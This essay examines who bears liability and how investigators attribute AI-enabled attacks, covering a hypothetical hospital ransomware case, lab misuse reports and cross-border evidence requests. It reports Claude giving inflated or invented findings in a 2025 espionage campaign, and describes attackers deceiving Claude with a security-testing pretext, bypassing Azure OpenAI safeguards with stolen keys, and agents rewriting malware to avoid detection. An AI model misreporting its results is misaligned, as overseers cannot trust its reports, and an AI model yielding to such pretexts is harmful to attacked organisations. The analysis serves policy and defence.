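# Who answers for AI-enabled harm when the perpetrator cannot be identified

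## Harm with a victim but no defendant

People use AI models to break into computers, defraud strangers and make abusive images of people who never agreed to them. Most countries already treat these acts as crimes, and responsibility falls first on the perpetrator, meaning the person or group that intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm. In some cases, though, the victim can document the damage but nobody can identify the attacker, or the attacker lives where no court order has any effect. The loss may then fall on the victim, the public, or one of the companies whose services the attacker used, including the company that trained the model.

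### A hospital and an unknown attacker

In a hypothetical case, an unidentified attacker sends an AI agent (a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a long task by itself) into a hospital's computer network. The agent moves from machine to machine and encrypts the patient records, so that staff cannot read them without a key that only the attacker holds. The attacker then demands a ransom. The hospital estimates its loss, excluding any ransom, at $3 million in technicians' fees, cancelled operations and lost income.

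The case has two versions. In the paid-service version, the attacker opened an account with the model's developer, the organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it, and sent every instruction through the developer's servers. The developer has an account record, a payment and perhaps a log of the whole attack, and it could have closed the account. In the open-weight version, the attacker rented computers by the hour and ran a model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and use without the developer's involvement. The developer saw none of the attack. The hospital's loss is the same in both versions, but the evidence and the list of firms that could have stepped in are very different.

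In October 2026 the University of New Mexico Health System diverted ambulances and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). A month later suspected ransomware forced the University Hospital of Guadeloupe to return to pen and paper, and doctors postponed surgeries and suspended some cancer treatments. French prosecutors opened an investigation, but it was unclear who was behind the attack, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*. Neither account mentions AI, so both are evidence only of how such incidents can disrupt hospital care.

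Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described a case from Argentina in CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacker chose a healthcare organisation and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes the agent found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, an old type of weakness in which a website passes an attacker's text to its database as a command.

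Some incidents resemble the hospital case, but the parties who might be responsible are known. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. When a model does damage during its developer's own tests, no outsider set out to cause harm, and it is clear which firm to ask about the test's safeguards. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian user whose agent, asked to get a place in a sold-out fitness class, allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. The user and the companies are known in that case too, though a court might struggle to divide the blame between them.

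### Unnamed, out of reach, or unable to pay

"There is no defendant" can mean at least three things, and each leaves the hospital with different remedies.

If the police never learn who attacked the hospital, prosecutors have nobody to put on trial. Courts in England and the United States let claimants sue unnamed persons, but claimants mainly use these cases to make banks and service providers hand over records or freeze money. A claimant who wins can collect only from whatever assets turn up. The police can also act against property, for example by seizing a server or taking over a web domain. This may prevent the next attack, but it will rarely repay the hospital.

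Attribution means establishing which machine, person and sponsor are behind a harmful act. Even when it succeeds, the authorities may be unable to arrest the attacker because the state where the attacker lives refuses to hand them over. Prosecutors can still publish charges and wait for the attacker to travel. A government can impose sanctions and freeze any property inside its own borders. The hospital can sue, and will probably win because nobody will defend the case, but it can collect only where the attacker has assets and the local courts will enforce the judgment.

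Or the police arrest the attacker, who turns out to be a nineteen-year-old with a laptop and some debts. The criminal process works, with a trial, a sentence and an order to repay, but the hospital never recovers most of its $3 million. Lawyers call a person judgment-proof if they can't pay the damages or fine a court would impose, or if they are beyond the court's reach, so the attacker abroad may be judgment-proof too, even if rich.

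These cases support different conclusions about third parties. If the attacker is in prison and penniless, punishment has deterred about as much as it can, and only compensation is missing. Insurance or a public fund could provide it without anyone finding a developer at fault. If nobody can identify the attacker, both deterrence and compensation have failed, so there is a stronger reason to look for another party who could have stopped the attack. An attacker sheltering abroad falls between these cases, because published charges at least restrict their foreign travel, though that may be a small penalty.

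### Everyone between the developer and the hospital

Several firms may have handled part of the attack without knowing it. The usual list has six places for such firms, and the firms that fill them differ between the two versions of the case.

| Actor | Paid-service version | Open-weight version |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Runs the model, holds the account records, can cut off access | Released the weights earlier, sees nothing of the attack |
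| Host: runs a model for others, rents out the computers it runs on, or stores its weights for download | The developer itself, or the cloud company whose machines it uses | The site that stores the weights, and the company that rents out the computers |
| Deploying business: builds a product on somebody else's model | None, unless the attacker worked through such a product | None, since the attacker set the model up |
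| Intermediary: any other firm the perpetrator passes through | The payment company behind the subscription, an exchange that handles a ransom | The registrar of the attacker's web domain, an exchange that handles a ransom |
| Perpetrator | An account holder with an unknown or false name | A renter of computers with an unknown or false name |
| Victim | The hospital and its patients | The hospital and its patients |

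The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, has linked recent incidents to attack software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An API is the channel through which other software sends requests to a model. These two routes match the two versions of the hospital case, except that in the API route a reseller now stands between the developer and the attacker, so the account the developer sees may not be the attacker's.

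The attack software is also hard to place. The NCSC calls these programs "agentic offensive frameworks" and says their makers intended them for red teaming, in which a security team attacks an organisation's systems by agreement to find weaknesses. The most prominent at present is Artex. The makers of such a framework may not have trained or hosted a model, and they don't fit comfortably into any of the six places.

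The perpetrator may also be several people. In *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes*, Fiorinelli and Zucca (2025) describe a market in which specialists sell hacking tools and services to criminals who lack the skill to make their own. They argue that generative AI now lets a person with limited technical knowledge do alone what used to take collaborators. If they are right, the police also lose some potential witnesses, because those collaborators are no longer involved. There may be more than one organization on the victim's side too. In Guadeloupe, investigators were examining whether the hackers got in through an IT supplier.

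### The kinds of liability

Criminal liability is responsibility to the state, which prosecutes and punishes. The prosecution has to prove guilt to a high standard and, for most serious offences, show that the accused intended the harm or knew of it. The hospital's attacker clearly had that intent or knowledge, but a developer that knew nothing of the attack normally would not. Fiorinelli and Zucca point out that neither EU cybercrime legislation nor the EU's AI Act directly addresses the criminal misuse of generative AI, so prosecutors have to rely on existing offences such as hacking and extortion.

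Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The hospital would sue in a civil court, where the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal court, and would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and so caused the loss. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts applying current law are unlikely to go further than negligence against AI makers, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Negligence is hard for claimants to prove while norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still forming. Members of Congress also disagree about whether technology companies should owe their users a duty of care.

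Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it caused even if it took every sensible precaution. The claimant still has to prove that the firm caused the harm, which is difficult in the open-weight version of the hospital case.

Under product liability, the maker or seller of a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes. Many legal systems do not require proof of carelessness, so the category overlaps with strict liability, but the claimant must show a defect. A new EU directive that applies from December 2026 will make it easier for individuals to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software. An injured patient might have a claim under the directive, but the hospital as an institution would not. It is also unclear whether following an attacker's instructions makes a model defective.

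Third-party liability is legal responsibility for a harm that someone else directly caused. It can be strict or based on negligence, so it is better understood as describing who pays than as a separate standard of fault. Residual liability is a narrower version in which the third party pays only when nobody can identify the perpetrator or make them pay. Under that rule, a developer would owe the hospital nothing if the police caught an attacker who had $3 million in the bank.

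More than one party can be liable at once. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for the firms that host and deploy models when their choices contribute to the harm. Lior also thinks courts can sometimes infer fault without examining a model's inner workings, as they might when a self-driving car runs a red light. The inference is weaker in the hospital case, because running a red light is evidence that the car itself failed, while encrypted records prove that someone attacked the hospital but are little evidence of how careful the developer was.

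### The loss stays with the hospital by default

If none of these claims succeeds, the hospital bears the $3 million loss. This default allocates the loss, though it tends to look like the absence of a policy, probably because it requires no new law or ruling. An insurer may reimburse the hospital and recover the money through premiums, or taxpayers may cover a public hospital's deficit. In either case, the people who pay had no more to do with the attack than the developer's shareholders did. The patients whose operations the hospital postponed may receive no compensation.

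There is a case for the default of leaving the loss where it falls. According to the NCSC, good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen in the recent attacks, and the hospital is the party that can patch its own computers. If it could pass every loss on to a developer, it might patch them less carefully. But the agency also describes tools that search exhaustively and cheaply and can find a forgotten key in minutes, so the standard a hospital must meet is rising for reasons outside its control, and patients cannot patch the computers at all. Leaving the loss where it falls therefore needs to be justified, as does shifting it to the developer.

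### Autumn 2026 in figures

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, an NCSC blog post of 24 November 2026, three of the agency's officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but gave no count. Three weeks earlier, at the launch of the agency's annual report, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of software flaws coming to light, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two statements are compatible, because if existing attackers switch to AI tools, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises even when the total does not.

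Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, counts the personal-data breaches through unauthorised access that companies report to it. Its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access") lists 166 reports in April 2026, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from about ten in September to about fifty-two in October. The Commission has received 2,094 reports since April, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com staff, 2026).

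These figures count reports, and one attack can produce several. A company and the contractor that handles its data may both report the same event, and an attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers. The October figures are preliminary, and for 197 of the 830 reports the number of people affected was unknown. The count also leaves out sectors such as finance and telecoms, which report to other authorities. It does not record whether AI was involved, and Nippon.com's staff say only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools.

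A Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms suggests that the October rise was international (*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, Claims Journal, 2026). Many of the firms put the increase in breaches between 30% and 100%. Kroll's caseload was up 72% on a year earlier and Booz Allen Hamilton's 27%, while Sygnia, an Israeli company, saw attacks triple and turned victims away. But Sophos and Huntress had flat incident counts, and Rapid7 had 41% more incidents but no increase in severe ones. The firms also used different baselines, and some counted requests for help, which could overstate the rise because victims that Sygnia turned away presumably called other firms.

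These numbers don't measure AI's own contribution. That would require knowing how many of the attacks would have happened anyway, by hand or a few months later. Traces of an AI tool in a hospital's logs establish that the attacker used it, but not that the attacker needed it. The NCSC says that the weaknesses are old and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability, though they are fast, thorough and cheap. The Argentine case fits that description, since a competent human could have found the same flaw. It is reasonable to guess that AI mostly increases the number of attacks, but that number can rise for other reasons, and none of these sources separates AI's effect from the rest.

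The figures also don't show how many of the attackers anyone has named. That would take statistics on arrests and convictions, which could be used to calculate the enforcement gap, the difference between the number of offences and the number that lead to an arrest or conviction. The NCSC finds the current frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect. But detecting an intruder doesn't identify them, and threat analysts told CyberScoop that hackers increasingly build new malware for each target, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools.

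## How investigators trace an attack to a person

The hospital's technicians can often work out how the attacker got in long before anyone knows who it was. To identify a defendant, investigators have to connect the traces on the hospital's computers to the machines that sent the commands, those machines to an account or a payment, and that account or payment to a person. If that person was working for a gang or a government, investigators also have to identify which one.

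Investigators can succeed at one step and fail at the next. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lin points out that which step matters depends on how someone wants to respond to the attack. A hospital trying to stop an intrusion in progress needs to identify the machine, while a prosecutor needs to identify the person. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that uncertainty tends to grow as the questions move from the technical to the political. Forensic evidence can settle how an intruder got in, but a motive is a hypothesis that analysts have to test against other sources. Their Q Model is a set of questions about how the attack worked, what kind of operation it belonged to, and who was behind it and why. An answer to any of these can send analysts back to the others, so the model isn't a checklist.

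Many investigations barely start. Rid and Buchanan observe that the amount of damage often determines how much effort goes into attribution, and that a company that sees no obvious harm may simply improve its defences. Investigators will probably pursue a hospital's $3 million loss but not a person's $400 loss to a caller with a cloned voice.

### From the hospital's computers to the attacker's

Security analysts call the traces left by an intrusion "indicators of compromise". They include internet addresses, the fingerprints of malicious files (short values computed from a file's contents, which match when the files are identical) and the attacker's habits, such as a particular way of moving from one machine to another. Analysts compare these traces with those from earlier attacks.

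A match is evidence that the same tool or server was used twice, and sometimes that the same people were involved. Rid and Buchanan give the example of Stuxnet, a program built to sabotage industrial control systems, and Duqu, which gave its operators remote access to computers. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both, because the programs shared code that was not widely available. Code that is common among intruders is hardly any help. Timing can also be a clue. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, the evidence included servers that went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. That pattern is consistent with the accusation, but also with anyone else working office hours in the same time zone.

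Investigators trace an IP address in the hospital's logs to an internet provider or hosting company, which they can order to disclose which customer was using it. In Lin's example, the customer is an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. An intruder in Greece had taken over her computer, which may hold traces of the next machine in the chain. Investigators repeat the process until they reach the attacker's machine or run out of evidence.

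Investigators often lose the trail for mundane reasons. A provider may keep its records of who had which address only briefly, or many customers may share one address. The victim may also have kept poor logs. In TechTarget's *The prosecution gap*, Dana Simberkoff of the data security company AvePoint argues that many organisations aren't prepared to preserve the evidence a prosecution would need. If the next machine is abroad, investigators may need a foreign government's help, which can arrive after the records are gone. Rented computers are more promising because the rental company may have registration details and logs. In the open-weight version of the hospital case, that company is probably the best lead.

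### Accounts, payments and names

A rental company or an AI provider will have some record of its customer, perhaps an email address, a payment card and the IP addresses used to log in. Some of this may be false, so investigators also trace the payments.

The hospital's attacker would probably demand cryptocurrency. Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, so investigators can follow a ransom from one address to another, but the ledger contains no names. Investigators get a name if the money reaches an exchange that checked its customer's identity and will disclose it. TechTarget reports that weak identity checks at peer-to-peer exchanges and laundering across several ledgers are common obstacles.

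Even if these methods lead the police to a named account holder, somebody else may have used the account with a stolen password. Lin compares this to knowing whose car killed a pedestrian without knowing who was driving. The police need further evidence that the account holder was at the keyboard, such as a seized laptop or a witness. Typing rhythm may be distinctive enough to link two intrusions to one individual, but Lin notes that it can't identify that individual unless a database already connects it to a name. Investigators rarely find a single decisive clue, so they have to decide how many weak ones are enough.

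Offenders' carelessness often supplies much of the missing evidence. In a 2014 case that Rid and Buchanan describe, Nathaniel Hartley of CrowdStrike started with "cpyy", a nickname an intruder had used in several breaches. Registration data connected the nickname to a real name, and Hartley then found an online photo album. Pictures in a folder called "office" showed military hats and recognisable buildings, which Hartley matched to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, though they add that two other security firms, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical about research into online personas. Some scepticism is reasonable because people can register things under other people's names, but the photographs make this case strong.

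### The sponsor

In Lin's example, an intruder working from Greece is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's head is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer. Over dinner, the officer complained about activity at the American facility that the intruder later attacked. As far as the story goes, nobody ordered the attack. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case against Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and that there is no agreed convention for choosing among them. Even when every fact is known, someone still has to make a political judgment about who is responsible.

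Investigators can also identify the sponsor of an attack without identifying the people who carried it out. In 2013 the security company Mandiant linked a long espionage campaign to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army with high confidence. It also profiled several of the hackers but was much less sure of their real names.

Private sponsors can be just as hard to identify. In a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), investigators traced about 70 fabricated news websites to a single account and then to a French advertising agency. Anthropic believes the agency was selling political influence, but could not confirm who the customers were. In the hospital case, the police could prosecute the attacker without knowing who, if anyone, sponsored the attack. They would still want to know whether a state was involved, because that affects the chance that anyone will hand the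 attacker over.

### How much certainty is enough

Four common responses to an attack require different amounts of proof.

| Response | Who decides | What the decision-maker needs | Does it need a name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an account | The provider | Good reason to think the account broke the rules | No |
| Sanctions | A government | Reasonable grounds, under its own law, to connect a person or organisation to the attack | Usually, though an organisation's name may do |
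| Civil judgment | A court | Proof that the claim is more likely true than not, or a defendant who never responds | Not always |
| Conviction | A court or jury | Proof beyond reasonable doubt that this person committed the act with the required state of mind | In practice, yes |

The low threshold for blocking makes sense because a wrongly blocked customer loses a service and can complain. Anthropic did not have to identify the account holders when it banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards or investigators had picked out the accounts.

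A company can even win a lawsuit without knowing the defendants' names. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, a US federal judge found that Microsoft had established its claims and granted a default judgment and permanent injunction against unidentified defendants. Such a judgment mainly gives the company authority over websites and servers. Named defendants may appear in court to contest the case. SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators* describes how two alleged operators of a network of hijacked computers persuaded the court to cancel an early default, but later lost after failing to cooperate with the exchange of evidence.

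A conviction is much harder, partly because prosecutors have to prove the accused's state of mind. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* explains that, for most ordinary American offences, they must prove that the accused knew the facts that made the conduct criminal. Even if complete server records traced an attack to the right laptop, prosecutors would still have to prove what its owner knew.

This partly explains why officials can announce with great confidence who attacked a hospital and then put nobody on trial. They may be confident about which group or military unit was responsible, but a criminal court needs an individual. Rid and Buchanan see identifying the organisation or government as the ultimate goal of attribution, and identifying individuals mostly as a means to it. They also think states with strong intelligence agencies are better at attribution because they can add intercepted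 calls and emails to the forensic evidence. Agencies are least willing to expose those sources in open court. "High confidence" is also an analyst's judgment that no defence lawyer has had a chance to challenge.

Sometimes prosecutors have enough evidence to charge a named suspect but do not have the suspect in custody. TechTarget gives the example of Dmitry Khoroshev, whom the United States indicted in May 2024 as the alleged administrator of the ransomware group LockBit. He is probably still in Russia.

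Attribution is sometimes possible. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, holds that, contrary to conventional wisdom, investigators have attributed much of the significant activity. ORF America notes that public attributions are still rare, and says it is fair to criticise them for thin evidence and low stated confidence. Both can be right if governments know more than they publish. But significant activity here mostly means operations that interest governments, and an ordinary fraud or ransom case probably gets far less attention.

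### What a hosted model adds

In the paid-service version of the hospital case, the developer may have kept the attacker's prompts, a new kind of evidence. An investigator with only the malware has to infer what its user was trying to do, but prompts may contain the plan in the attacker's own words. Those words are also evidence of the state of mind that prosecutors have to prove.

Users sometimes reveal information about themselves through their prompts and account details. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts that asked ChatGPT to edit work reports about running fake personas on social media. OpenAI concluded that the users probably belonged to a team at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. OpenAI could not establish the exact institution behind another group, whose prompts used the vocabulary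 of China's public security system. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the useful link was an email address that someone had used to register a ChatGPT account. The same address had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files.

In an espionage case from its September 2026 report, Anthropic traced the operation to Chinese-speaking users, probably in the city of Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned this, but the student may have discussed the job search with its chatbot. Anthropic banned the accounts and did not publish the students' names. The case is an example of account activity narrowing a search to particular people,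 though it led to no reported arrest.

Investigators need to interpret these records carefully because they show what someone typed into an account but not who typed it. The user may also have lied, and the model's replies may be wrong.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The last two problems arose in the campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, while the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, according to Anthropic. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

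The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. A prosecutor could use that as evidence of deceit, because the targets had not agreed to a test. But a defendant lower down the organisation might claim to have believed the story. Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work. A log entry recording a successful break-in is therefore weak evidence until somebody checks the system.

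Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", as SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported. Anthropic's own account names no individual, mentions no arrest and gives no evidence for the attribution, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust. The attribution may well be correct, but it would not help a prosecutor much.

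### Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unidentified people over what it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the defendants used stolen API keys, the credentials that identify a customer's software, to access Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They then bypassed its safety measures and generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Some members built the tools, others supplied them to users, and the users made the images. The keys belonged to Microsoft's customers, so account records alone would have led investigators to the victims of the theft.

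The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that after the filings became public in January 2025, members speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were. One post claimed that a member called "Fiz" had leaked a real name on two programming sites. Others published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members emailed those lawyers to blame someone else in the group. Such a tip gives investigators a name to check against other records, though an informant with a grudge can be wrong or lying.

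On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, whom it placed in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It still knew several others only by an alias or a country. It had also identified one person in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for a similar reason. Microsoft said it was preparing referrals to American and foreign police.

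Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, mentions the seizure of Storm-2139's domains but no arrest or final judgment. This suggests, but does not prove, that there were none, because the list includes such outcomes for other cases. An operation against a phishing service called RaccoonO365 led to arrests in Nigeria in December 2025, and an Egyptian court sentenced members of another phishing group to two to three years in prison in February 2026. Microsoft had ample money, a court order and indiscreet opponents, and it identified four people in the Storm-2139 case in about three months. That seems to have been enough to disrupt the group without sending anyone to prison.

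### What AI takes away from investigators

Stolen keys have since become a regular part of AI-assisted crime. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, who ran a month-long campaign in 2026 using only stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' rightful owners. If the hospital's attacker had also used a stolen key, the developer's records might have led the police to an innocent small business. The records would still help investigators reconstruct the attack, but finding the thief would require a separate investigation.

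AI also weakens some of the clues investigators have relied on. Anthropic no longer considers an operation's sophistication a reliable sign of a well-funded group, probably a state, because individuals now run campaigns that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. Many attackers also start from the same public frameworks, so shared code is less distinctive, much as Rid and Buchanan observed of common software modules. The Changsha group's agents kept working while their owners were away, so hours of activity are a poorer guide to an attacker's time zone. In a Russian espionage case, agents rewrote the group's malware whenever a security product recognised it, so the fingerprint of one version may not match the next.

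Even so, Anthropic linked that Russian operation to a known group, Midnight Blizzard. One operator was a Russian speaker with a recognisable nickname, and the targets, mainly Ukrainian and European government and defence organisations, fitted Russian interests. Using AI to rewrite code doesn't change what the attackers are after. Attackers who use AI can also still be careless. A suspected member of the data-theft group ShinyHunters used Claude extensively but exposed the address of a server and the credentials for several messaging bots.

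When an attacker runs a model locally, investigators must again rely on tracing rented computers and money and on the attacker's mistakes, and they may have trouble proving which model was used. But the agent itself may have left records. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude wrote files recording the systems it had found, the credentials it had taken and the progress of each attack. An agent running on an open-weight model could keep similar notes, and police who seized the right machine might find them.

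Nobody knows what share of attackers use local models. OpenAI notes that the Chinese strategy of "cyber special operations" emphasises local models, although the two operations in its June 2026 report used ChatGPT. Attackers can also combine services, which leaves each provider with only part of the record. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform and sometimes involves several models.

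### What the laboratories' reports count

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from hacking and fraud to weapons development. Anthropic chose the cases as the most notable and novel it had found, and says they are not typical misuse. OpenAI's June report covers only two groups of accounts. Neither report can be used to estimate how much AI-enabled crime there is or what proportion of offenders are identified.

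Anthropic's total of 832 banned accounts is hard to interpret. One person may hold several accounts, and several people may share one. The total would rise if misuse became more common, but also if Anthropic got better at spotting it. It also leaves out people who use local models.

The usual outcome in these reports is a ban, often with information passed to the authorities or other companies. Arrests rarely appear, which may be partly because of timing. The Egyptian sentences on Microsoft's list came 15 months after Microsoft seized the group's domains, and a laboratory that publishes within a few months of a ban would miss an arrest a year later. But readers can't tell from the reports whether bans lead to prosecutions. Laboratories could help by publishing how many of their old cases they referred to the police and what came of them.

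### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a pattern that a developer builds into a model's output, for instance by slightly favouring certain words or by changing an image in ways people don't notice. Software designed to look for the pattern can detect it. A provenance record is signed information, attached to a file, about which tool made or edited it. The best-known standard for such records is C2PA, which a coalition of technology and media companies maintains.

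Either could help with abusive images or cloned voices, where the model's output is itself the harmful thing. Investigators who detected a mark would know which provider to approach, and the provider could then search its records for the account that made the file. Including an account code in the mark would shorten the search, but it would also make every ordinary user's work traceable, including a dissident's pamphlet. With or without the code, investigators would end up with an account, which may be stolen.

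The marks are also easy to lose. Ordinary editing and compression can weaken a watermark, and many platforms discard the information attached to a file when someone uploads it. A developer can't ensure that an open-weight model keeps adding a mark once other people control the software. A missing mark is therefore no evidence that a person made the image. When investigators do find a mark, they do best to treat it as a lead and confirm it from the provider's records.

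Watermarks offer the hospital very little help. The attacker's agent produced mostly commands and code, which must be exact to work and so leave little freedom to hide a pattern. If a model wrote the ransom note, that note could carry a watermark because it is ordinary prose, but three or four sentences are probably too few for reliable detection.

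## How evidence is obtained from another country

Suppose the hospital is in Germany, the model's developer is in California, and the attacker rented a server in a third country. German police can examine the hospital's computers, but they have no power to make an American company open its customer records. US authorities have to do that for them, usually under a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), an agreement under which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case.

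The first American MLAT, with Switzerland, took effect in 1977. *Cross-Border Data Requests* (Rizer and Hobson, 2017) traces the other early treaties largely to the war on drugs, when governments wanted help prosecuting traffickers and finding their money. By 2016 the United States had treaties with more than 60 countries. Where there is no treaty, a court can send a foreign court a letter rogatory, a request that depends on the foreign court's goodwill. An answer typically takes more than a year, if it comes at all. MLATs generally cover only criminal cases, so the hospital couldn't use one to find somebody to sue.

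### A request from Germany to California

Suppose files left behind by the agent point to an account with the developer. A German prosecutor drafts a request describing the suspected offence, the account, the dates and the records wanted. Mistakes in the request can cause long delays because they may come to light only months later. To get the content of communications, which presumably includes the attacker's prompts, the prosecutor has to show probable cause, the American standard for a search warrant. Roughly, this means giving facts that make it likely that the account holds evidence of a crime. If the prosecutor states only that the account is relevant, the request will probably come back with questions.

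Germany's central authority, the government office that handles these requests, checks the papers and sends them to its American counterpart, the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. Either office may have a backlog.

The American office decides whether the treaty allows it to help. Many treaties have a dual criminality rule, which lets a state refuse if the act would not be a crime under its own law, at least when the request calls for a search or another coercive step. The rule shouldn't hold up the hospital's case, since hacking and extortion are crimes in both countries. It is more likely to matter for newer offences. For example, a problem could arise if a country that punishes making a sexual deepfake needs evidence from one that punishes only publishing it. States can usually also refuse a request that threatens their security or concerns what they regard as a political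 offence.

The office may also reject cases that are too small. Rizer and Hobson report that Germany objected to this policy in a letter, arguing that the treaty creates a duty to help and contains no exception for minor crimes. The hospital's loss is presumably large enough to qualify.

If the office accepts the request, a federal judge reviews it and authorises an order that American officials can serve on the company, as ZwillGen's *Responding to Foreign Requests for Data Through the MLAT Process* (2017) explains. A 2009 law lets the office apply directly to a court in Washington, but in 2017 it still lacked the staff to do so routinely and passed many requests to the 93 US Attorney's Offices. According to the office, prosecutors there often neglected foreign requests because their own cases had trial deadlines.

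The developer then searches its records and hands over what it has, or replies that it no longer has any. The Justice Department reviews the material, removes anything the order does not cover and sends the rest to Germany. If the records show that the attacker logged in through the rented server, the prosecutor has to start again with a request to the third country.

### The ten-month average

A review group appointed by the US president reported in 2013 that MLAT requests took ten months on average and some took considerably longer. People still often cite the ten-month figure, but the wait may have grown since, because the caseload of the American lawyers who process requests rose 81% in the six years before the Justice Department's 2016 budget. In that budget, the department projected a backlog of 18,000 extradition and assistance requests by 2020, but it was asking for money and so had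 a reason to project a large backlog.

More recent surveys record whether officials consider the length of the process a problem, but not how many months they waited, so ten months is only a rough guide. If it were still accurate, following an attacker through three countries, one after another, would take two and a half years.

### What prosecutors and companies report

The best recent evidence is the *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025*, which covers 2024. Europol, the EU's police agency, and Eurojust, which coordinates its prosecutors and judges, published it in July 2026. Of the EU judicial authorities that responded, 73% named the length of the process as one of their three main problems with requests to countries outside the EU, compared with 38% for requests within the EU under mutual legal assistance treaties (MLATs).

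Eurojust received 63 responses from the 27 member states, so 73% is about 46 people. The respondents volunteered, and Eurojust reached many of them through specialist cybercrime networks, whose members may handle harder cases than other prosecutors. But the same complaint appears in every edition of the report, and 67% of respondents from outside the EU made it too.

In the same survey, 41% said that at least once in 2024 the data they wanted from a foreign provider was already gone when they asked for it. Another 43% said they had made no such requests that year. Excluding them raises the proportion to about 72%, but that may be too high. Elsewhere in the survey, 86% of respondents named an EU cooperation procedure as one of their main ways of getting data from foreign providers in 2024, so some of the 43% probably read the question more narrowly than Eurojust intended. The figure counts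 officials who met the problem at least once, so it doesn't show what share of requests failed. Among those who met it, 34% said it significantly affected the outcome and 54% said it caused delays or complications.

Investigators can also ask a company directly to cooperate voluntarily. Europol and Eurojust added up the published figures of eight companies, including Google, Meta, TikTok and Reddit, and found that 76% of 303,289 requests from EU authorities succeeded in 2024, up from 58% in 2018. The rate ranged from 83% at Google to 10% at Reddit, and Google and Meta together received 82% of the requests.

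The 76% and the 73% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of requests and the second is a share of officials with a complaint. The survey did not measure a success rate for MLAT requests. Direct requests have advantages, since they skip both central authorities and the court, and the large companies have online portals and staff who handle little else. They are also easier to fulfill, because most ask for account details or connection logs. American law lets companies give these to foreign governments but generally bars them from handing over content. When a user lives outside the requesting country's jurisdiction, a company may tell the police to use an MLAT instead, which moves some of the difficult cases out of the voluntary system.

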